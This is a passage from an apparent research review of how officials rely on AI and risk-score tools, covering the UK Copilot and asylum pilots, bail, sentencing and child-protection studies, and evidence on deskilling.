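Copilot users wrote summaries much faster and more accurately. Their data analysis was slower and less accurate, and they made slides faster but with many mistakes. With two or three people in each group, one weak performer could account for any of these differences, and the department rightly treats the results as supplementary. The results also don't show whether the errors came from Copilot or from the people using it.

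Even so, in the diaries, only 54% of people who used Copilot for presentations were satisfied with the result, so they seem to have noticed that it made poor slides. For data analysis, at least 74% were satisfied, and they believed it saved them time. A wrong total is harder to spot than a clumsy slide. In the emissions experiment described earlier, participants likewise caught far more wrong digits than figures that broke a definition.

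The observed sessions matched the diaries for summaries and emails but not for data analysis or slides. Staff reported saving time on data analysis, but the observed users took longer. The diaries showed no saving on slides, but the observed users finished sooner and produced worse work. These differences make it hard to accept the department's conclusion that the sessions and diaries showed similar trends, suggesting that bias in people's own estimates had little effect.

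The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. Some users spent the saved time on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch.

### The asylum pilots

The Copilot trials mostly involved general office work, and the Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to front-line staff such as those in Jobcentres. The Home Office's pilots of its two asylum tools are more relevant to decisions about individuals. Caseworkers logged their time on each case, and Norris told Parliament that the logs for the summary tool covered 334 cases with a summary and 95 without.

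The 23-minute saving reported earlier implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. These figures cover caseworkers' time and presumably leave out the time specialists spent screening the summaries and removing the faulty 9%. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes per summary, the pilot used more Home Office staff time than it saved.

The pilot was too small to show reliably whether having a summary changed caseworkers' decisions. That would require comparing outcomes in the two groups, since neither the time saved nor the share of faulty summaries measures it. If about half of all claims succeeded, the two groups' grant rates would have had to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The pilot could easily have missed the effect of a tool that wrongly changed one decision in 20, which would affect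 500 people for every 10,000 claims.

Measuring outcomes alone would not be enough either, because a summary could lead caseworkers to wrongly refuse some people and wrongly accept others, and the two effects might cancel out in the grant rate. Having experienced staff decide a sample of the claims again, as described earlier, could reveal both kinds of error.

The error rate is also specific to the model and prompt tested. Alsherif (2026) writes in *Saving time, risking lives* that the summary tool uses ChatGPT-4. A different model might make fewer or different mistakes, so the Home Office would have to measure them again after any change to the model or prompt.

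The policy search tool saved more time. Norris reports an average saving of 37 minutes per case, based on 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. The tool writes new text as well as searching, as lawyers quoted by EIN, an immigration law website, point out. A caseworker can therefore over-rely on it by accepting its account of conditions in a country without opening the original note.

SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses either tool, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the tools' errors.

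### Dependence and skills

The public servants whom Mikalef and colleagues interviewed described generative AI as a partner that extended what they could do, but also as a threat to their ability to think independently, and they worried about over-reliance and losing skills. In the British trials, one official at the Department for Business and Trade recalled AI tools at a previous employer being "more of a crutch than a tool".

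Users also became attached to Copilot quickly. At the Department for Work and Pensions, half the users remembered being extremely interested in getting a licence at the start, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. Some called Copilot a "comfort blanket". When the Department for Business and Trade ended its pilot after three months, some users, particularly those with disabilities, found it hard to readjust to working without it.

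Not all of this should be treated as deskilling. Losing a good tool is annoying even for someone whose skills are intact, and three months is a short time to forget how to write a briefing. Copilot also let some people do things they had always found difficult. A user with a hearing disability could attend meetings without worrying about missing something, and a user with dyslexia became more confident about writing reports. Restricting Copilot to protect skills could take useful support away from these officials. None of the evaluations tested whether anyone's unaided work got worse, a question discussed in a later section.

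Managers and colleagues influence how much people rely on AI. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot less if their line manager was hesitant about it, and many at the Department for Work and Pensions applied for a licence because a manager encouraged them. Enthusiastic colleagues also spread its use by demonstrating it. Their demonstrations probably showed what the tool does well, and new users might learn more if they also saw a mistake that nearly reached a minister.

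Staff could tell agencies where such mistakes are likely and which would do the most damage. But only 29% of the managers surveyed by Otto and Donaghy said that anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66% wanted more say in how their department adopted it. Otto and Donaghy asked about enthusiasm and involvement, so their survey cannot show whether consulted staff check outputs more carefully.

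### Planting errors

None of the three Copilot evaluations measured over-reliance, so surveying more people would not have shown whether it occurred. When the Department for Work and Pensions planned its trial in summer 2024, it listed over-reliance as a risk, along with poor decisions if people did not oversee the outputs properly. But the 11 statistical tests it specified in advance covered only time, job satisfaction and users' satisfaction with the quality of their work.

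In the Los Angeles experiment described earlier, researchers did give benefits advisers some wrong suggestions, but on multiple-choice questions rather than in their everyday work.

The observed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade could have provided a more realistic test with little extra effort. The assignments already had a mark scheme, and because they were fictional, errors would not have put the public at risk. The researchers could have given some participants a prepared summary of the two reports with one false figure and one important omission, and given others a correct summary, instead of letting Copilot summarise the reports afresh. They could then have counted how many people repeated the false figure, how many restored the missing point and how many changed something that was right.

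The test would need far more than 11 people. If three out of six participants caught an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. With 200 participants, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. At one hour each, this would take 200 hours of staff time. If the average saving in the cross-government trial held for all 20,000 licence holders, they would save more than 8,000 hours a day.

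Participants should work on their own, with their usual access to the source documents and roughly their usual deadlines. The Department for Business and Trade asked people to share their screens and think aloud while a researcher watched. This is a good way to see how someone uses a tool, but few people skip a check when they know someone is watching.

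## Field studies of risk scores in courts, prisons and child protection

Field studies examine decisions that officials make on real cases, where a mistake can send someone to jail or leave a child in danger. The best of them can separate the tool's effect from differences between the cases. Some agencies show officials the scores for a random selection of cases and withhold them for the rest. In other studies, researchers compare people whose scores fall just above or just below a cut-off, or decisions made before and after an agency adopted a tool.

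Most of the tools are simple statistical scores. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on criminal courts and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But the average effect can be close to zero when some officials follow a score too readily and others reject it too readily, so the details of each study matter.

### A bail score for even-numbered cases

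In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must pay cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

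In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing risk scores and a recommendation changed a judge's decisions. Court staff gave the judge a printout of both only when the case number ended in an even digit. Cases were numbered in order of arrival, so the assignment was effectively random. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond 74.8% of the time without the printout and 74.4% of the time with it.

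Some changes don't show up in these totals. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what the tool recommended in every case, including those where the judge never saw the recommendation.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
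| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5%. Some decisions moved towards bail and others towards release, so the overall bail rate barely changed.

Finding out whether the new decisions were better is harder. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would miss court if released. If the judge, deciding without the scores, releases 150 people who then miss court, but only 140 when deciding with them, the scores must have led the judge to set bail for ten more of the people who would have missed court. Researchers can therefore calculate how the error rate changed without knowing the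 rate itself.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also estimated that the tool alone would have set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge's unaided decisions were better than the tool's if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrong release. People who care mainly about preventing missed court dates might reasonably disagree with that weighting.

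The judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations but did not reliably identify the wrong ones. These results come from interim data on one judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. A low score for a nonviolent offender led to a recommendation against jail or prison, and a high score for a sex offender raised the top of the recommended sentencing range, but judges could ignore both.

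*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below and just above the cut-offs. The two groups are much alike, but judges see a different recommendation for each, so the recommendation probably causes any sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

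The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. A second, system-wide comparison measured how outcomes changed for offenders who were eligible for scoring, relative to those who were not. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years.

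Much of this was a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing rather than algorithm aversion. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they are less blameworthy. After judges began receiving the scores, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

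A judge who rejects a high risk score for a 19-year-old may agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust. In that case the score is right about risk, but the judge hasn't made a mistake by departing from it. Under-reliance is a useful description only when the tool is designed for the same goal the official is pursuing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found by simulation that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants, so which policy is better depends on values as well as accuracy.

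For sex offenders, average sentences fell even though the policy allowed only for longer ones. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that low scores gave judges political protection. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than locking up someone who would not have. A judge can point to a low score if the decision goes wrong, which gives officials a reason to follow a tool even when they have learned nothing from it.

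### Do judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

Bail decisions are a cleaner test where judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States with such a law. Judges there receive two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, along with a recommendation to release or detain, which they often override.

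A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one because more people are free to commit it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. If 14 of the judge's 80 missed court or committed a crime, and only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have done so, the judge's overrides made the choice of whom to release worse.

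Some of the 80 people the algorithm would release were detained by the judge, so how they would have behaved is unknown. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges. Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar people but released different shares of them. The researchers tracked how misconduct changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and used this to estimate what it would be if everyone with a given range of scores went free.

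Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were similar to the others in years of experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been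 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These findings and those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, can both be true because the two studies tested different things. In Dane County, the researchers tested the recommendation with its built-in strictness, which was greater than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues removed strictness from the comparison and tested only whether the algorithm ranked people well. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. An agency with this problem should change the cut-off rather than rely on judges to override recommendations one case at a time.

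The 90% figure also depends on the assumption that judges pursued the goal the law gave them. The researchers found similar results across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes hidden goals a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. If the estimate is right, most of these judges under-relied on the algorithm. Banning overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also stop the judges whose overrides improve decisions.

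### Recommendations and elections

An official can respond to a score's prediction or to the recommendation attached to it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the two using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, so if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that to 65 to 70. McKay (2025), discussing the Kentucky research in *Who decides?*, explains that decisions changed even though the predictions had not.

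Albright suggests that recommendations change how much blame a judge faces when a decision goes wrong. A judge who releases someone against advice may take more of the blame if that person commits a crime, while a judge who followed advice can share it. This resembles the political protection that Stevenson and Doleac proposed in Virginia. Agencies therefore cannot assume that a score will have the same effect with a recommendation attached as it has alone.

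Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the tool more without noticeably improving their decisions. Accountability to an appeal court that examines reasons may work differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that pressure improves judgement.

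### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

None of the court studies shows what officials do when a tool malfunctions, and no ethical agency would deliberately display false scores about endangered children to find out. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool displayed false scores by accident, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study over-reliance.

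Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of earlier contact with welfare, criminal justice and other services. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without a visit.

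Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete histories. The displayed score was usually equal to or close to the correct one, but sometimes it was far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores staff should have seen. They excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

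The test compares cases with the same displayed score. If staff had relied only on that score, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate whether or not it was correct. Instead, among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited the first group, they opened a case or provided services for more than half, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had evidently noticed danger that the displayed score did not reflect, and so avoided many omission errors.

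They were less successful with scores that were too high, which invite commission errors.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Deserved the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Deserved the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Staff closed a third of the cases with a mandatory label, even though this required approval. They did so more often when the label was wrong, but still investigated 57% of those families. The overall investigation rate was about 45%, so the false labels may have led to some visits that would not have happened otherwise. The number cannot be known, because a family just below the threshold might have warranted a visit anyway. At lower scores, staff showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

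The recalculated score, which the tool would have displayed without the fault, could also be wrong about a child. The outcomes of the visits give some independent support, but they exist only for families that staff chose to investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the allegation and could open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. They think it also helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they ask whether later recruits would do as well. Even these experienced staff seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the software was systematically dropping information, so an agency cannot rely on staff judgement instead of monitoring the tool.

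### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a large Colorado county, this time with a control group. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, software randomly selected the families whose scores teams could see. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. The trial followed 4,681 children.

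The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It left out the new allegation, and workers could look up nearly everything else it was based on. Someone read the allegation aloud before anyone consulted the score. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it, and training gave examples of when a high or low score should not decide the case. Meeting notes recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

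The researchers judged the results by hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the algorithm controlled. Children whose teams had access to scores had about 13 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children, compared with about 17 in the control group, or 21% fewer. The evidence is suggestive (p = 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower than in the control group (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

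Two further checks support the finding. All six measures moved in the right direction. A temporary fault also hid the score from workers for 11% of the children assigned to the tool, and those children fared about the same as the control group. However, the trial did not detect a fall in repeat reports or in removals from home, though it was too small to provide much evidence about removals. It is also part of a research programme co-led by one of the tool's developers, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

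The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and a child with a high score was no more likely to get a visit when the team could see the score. But with the tool, investigations shifted towards children who later proved to be at greater risk of harm. Analysis of the meeting notes suggests that workers who had the score did not need to piece together a family's history and could spend more of the discussion on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

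In Allegheny County, by contrast, investigations followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, and investigations of families who qualified for the mandatory label rose sharply. Colorado had no such label. Albright's finding that a recommendation has its own effect may explain part of the difference, although the Allegheny comparison is between two periods and other things may have changed.

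### Why overrides helped in one place and hurt in another

The court and child-protection studies largely agree about simple over-reliance, finding that officials used the scores but did not follow them automatically. They disagree about whether this independence improved decisions. When hotline staff departed from the scores, their choices corresponded to real danger, but most of the mid-Atlantic judges would have done better to follow the algorithm.

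Information that officials have and the tool lacks is probably important. In both child-protection studies, the software had no access to the new allegation, which is often the best reason to visit or not to visit. A score computed from history and the judgment of a worker who has just heard about a bruise are based on different information, so combining them can help. Bail judges also have facts that the algorithm lacks, but many of these, such as an out-of-state address, predict misconduct poorly.

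The kind of error also differs. Staff can discover a factual error, such as a missing history, by opening a file, but the file won't show them when a reasonable prediction that someone will miss court is going to turn out wrong. Success at catching factual errors is therefore weak evidence that officials can improve on a sound forecast.

Officials in Colorado decided in teams, which may also have helped, while judges usually decide alone. The benefit of teams remains a plausible guess, because nobody has randomly assigned the same officials to decide both alone and in groups with these tools.

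### Override records from Spain

Two Spanish systems have much lower override rates. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess risks such as reoffending and breaking the conditions of temporary release, and the results inform parole decisions. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

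These override rates are far below the quarter of recommendations that the Dane County judge rejected, and critics have understandably taken them as signs of rubber-stamping. But an override rate means little unless we know how accurate the tool is, which is hard to establish here for the same reason as in the bail studies. If staff keep a high-risk prisoner inside, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. If police protect a woman with a high rating and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

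The records can also miss some of the officials' influence, because staff answer the questions from which each system calculates its rating. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger might choose the more alarming answer to an ambiguous question and get the rating the officer expected. The log would then show agreement, although the officer's judgement had determined the rating. It would also show agreement if an officer answered mechanically and accepted whatever rating appeared. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by studying how people complete the forms, or by getting a second assessment from someone who has not seen the rating.

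In 2025, Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, a revised system without the lowest of the old risk ratings. This limits the harm when police accept a rating that is too low, because every woman now receives at least the next level up. The change does not show whether officers question the ratings more often.

Interviews can reveal behaviour that override logs don't record. Thea Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most often, they combined the tool with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. This matches the findings from American courts and hotlines. But self-reports are weak evidence of how often people over-rely on a tool, as the pilots' questionnaire answers about false fire alerts showed.

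### Unequal overrides

Even if officials override a tool at a reasonable rate, they may do so more readily for some people than for others. American court studies give reason for concern about this. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts where the scores had most influence, sentences rose for Black defendants relative to white ones. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

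In an earlier draft of her study, Albright (2023) reports a similar result for bail in Kentucky, where recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising a still earlier version, give two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. The first cause can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats the people in their own court equally.

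The child-protection studies found no such widening. In Allegheny County, staff became more likely to investigate both Black and white children who qualified for the mandatory label, with a slightly larger increase for white children. The increase did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar scores, while teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. The tool may have given workers a reason to treat a low-risk Black child like any other low-risk child, but only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

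In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but had little effect on racial differences.

Local conditions may explain part of the difference between the court and child-protection findings. The Colorado county is mostly white, its managers trained staff not to decide on the score alone, and its workers discussed each case together. Agencies should record overrides by group and by direction. If officials reject 10% of recommendations for every group, but mostly towards leniency for one group and towards severity for another, the override rates will be equal even though the groups are treated differently.

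### From scores to language models

Some of these findings should carry over to LLMs because they concern the official's position rather than the software. A judge who fears blame has the same reason to follow a chatbot's recommendation as one from a points table. Officials whose goals differ from those the tool was designed to serve will still depart from its recommendations, and if they do so more often for some groups than for others, they can create a disparity that was not in the recommendations.

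The reassuring results apply less well to LLM summaries. Workers in Colorado heard the whole allegation before they saw a risk score, and the score could not replace it. An LLM summary is often the first thing an official reads about a case, and sometimes the only thing. Hotline staff could correct a faulty score because they could find the missing records in a few clicks and had time to look. Checking a summary against a long transcript takes much longer.

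Errors in a risk score are also more regular than errors in an LLM's summary. The same inputs give the same score, so researchers could recalculate what the hotline tool should have displayed and compare it with what staff did. An LLM's summary can vary from one run to the next, so researchers would have no single correct version to recalculate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested an LLM on the Dane County cases and found that it made worse bail decisions than the judge. This is evidence against replacing the judge with that model, but the test did not measure what the judge would have done after reading the model's advice. The court could test this with its own method, by giving the judge the LLM's output only in even-numbered cases and comparing the decisions.

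## Evidence that judgement weakens with use

The hotline workers in Allegheny County who caught faulty risk scores had learned to judge reports of abuse before they had a tool. If an agency uses a tool for long enough, most of its staff will never have worked without one. Warnings about this usually combine three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
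|---|---|
| People think less while the tool is present | Similar tasks with and without the tool, with a record of what people read and check |
| People get worse at the task when the tool is gone | Tests without the tool before and after months of use, alongside similar people who never had it |
| Newcomers never learn the task | Beginners randomly assigned to learn with or without the tool, then tested without it |

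Each claim can be true without the others. An experienced caseworker might skim transcripts whenever a summary is available, but still read them as well as ever when there isn't one. The main studies tested doctors, programmers, students and online volunteers, but no officials.

### Less thought while the tool is on

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they were confident the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident they could do it themselves. Their accounts also suggest that they spent less effort gathering information and more effort verifying it.

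These are self-reports, and people who accept a wrong answer without thinking may not remember that there was anything to check. People may also trust AI more with easy tasks that need little thought anyway. Everyone in the survey used AI regularly, so there is no comparison group, and the survey did not measure what anyone could do without AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two laboratory experiments that measured attention more directly. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when AI was marking suspicious growths. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

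### Worse results when the tool is off

The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

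| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the drop. The researchers suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and focused without it.

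The main weakness is that no group of doctors went without AI throughout, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

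The Polish doctors' detection rate with AI adds to these doubts. In randomised trials, AI tools raise detection rates by about 8 percentage points on average, yet these doctors' rate with AI was lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate AI's benefit because regular exposure to it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order.

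A longer study, described in the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline in doctors' detection without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25%. This study was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI system.

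Randomised experiments can rule out changes in workload as an explanation, but so far they have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants practised fractions with or without a chatbot that had the answers, then tried three more problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these problems, while the others solved 74%.

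Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers screened out people who could not do basic fractions. They used the practice problems, which weaker participants could pass with the chatbot's help. A second experiment screened people beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

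The chatbot group probably had less practice just before the test, or tried less hard once the chatbot was gone, since there was no penalty for wrong answers. A 15-minute session is unlikely to destroy a skill people learned at school.

### Learning with the answer at hand

Trainees are in a different position because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar code library, either with or without a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.)

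The gap in quiz scores between programmers with and without the chatbot was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to supervise an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the unaided group running into more errors and having to fix them. Programmers who relied on the chatbot to write or repair their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged at least 65%. These were groups of two to seven people who chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious.

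Participants took the quiz straight after a task of at most 35 minutes, and over half of them had coded for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how working programmers pick up one new skill, but not whether beginners fail to learn a profession or whether the gap lasts.

Larger experiments with students suggest that the effect on skill depends on what the tool provides. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more and caused no detectable harm in the exam.

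AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students with access to an assistant did better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim in either direction about the whole population.

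### No tests of officials

Nobody seems to have published a study that tested how well caseworkers or analysts work without their tool, before and after a long period of using it, or that compared recruits who trained with and without one, though agencies may have unpublished results. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could gradually hand over critical tasks to an assistant and lose skills through lack of practice, but does not measure this. Officials have told interviewers they worry about losing skills, but this doesn't show that they have lost any.

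The results from medicine could understate or overstate the risk in government. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations without it, so they had regular practice, while an official whose tool is always on might have none. But a caseworker who must write a reasoned decision still practises part of the skill, even when a tool has summarised the evidence.

### Why reviewers need the skill

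Human oversight depends on officials noticing when a tool is wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that people with strong decision-making skills are better at recognising and overriding an AI's mistakes. The experiment on company emissions is consistent with this, since participants missed most of the errors they could spot only by understanding the definitions.

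Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. An official can confirm a date by opening the transcript, even if they could not have summarised it well. But only an official who knows how to decide the case can notice that a draft refusal applies the wrong standard of proof, or that the interviewer never asked about an obvious danger.

Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 500 of 10,000 cases. If experienced officials catch 60% of the errors and their successors catch only 30%, the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 350. The agency might not notice, because it would still decide the same number of cases. If officials never rejected correct advice, the override rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and managers could easily conclude that the tool had improved.

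### When an agency loses its experts

An agency can also lose expertise by cutting experienced posts because a tool now does much of the work, even if no individual official's skills have weakened. Experienced staff handle the hardest cases, train recruits and can tell whether a new version of the tool is worse than the old one. If the last people who can teach the work have left, the agency will not regain the skill by switching the tool off.

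There is little evidence from government that officials' judgement weakens as they use AI tools. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department uses AI to monitor incidents around nuclear security sites and other locations. The department's inventory states that the AI is used "in place of a large team". Stephen Weymouth, a Georgetown University professor, interprets this to mean that the department is using AI instead of building and staffing a similar system itself. The department therefore seems to have avoided hiring a team, and the article does not show that it cut experienced staff.

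An agency can also lose expertise more slowly if it stops hiring juniors. Fan cites economic research on how automating entry-level tasks removes the work juniors learn from, and early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. Hiring figures from firms do not measure lost expertise in government, but an agency that gives its simple cases to a tool may later lack senior reviewers, because many of them would have learned the job on those cases.

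### Do skills disappear or shift?

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who stop practising one task can get better at another. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might inspect the bowel more completely or think harder about treatment. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or misleading.

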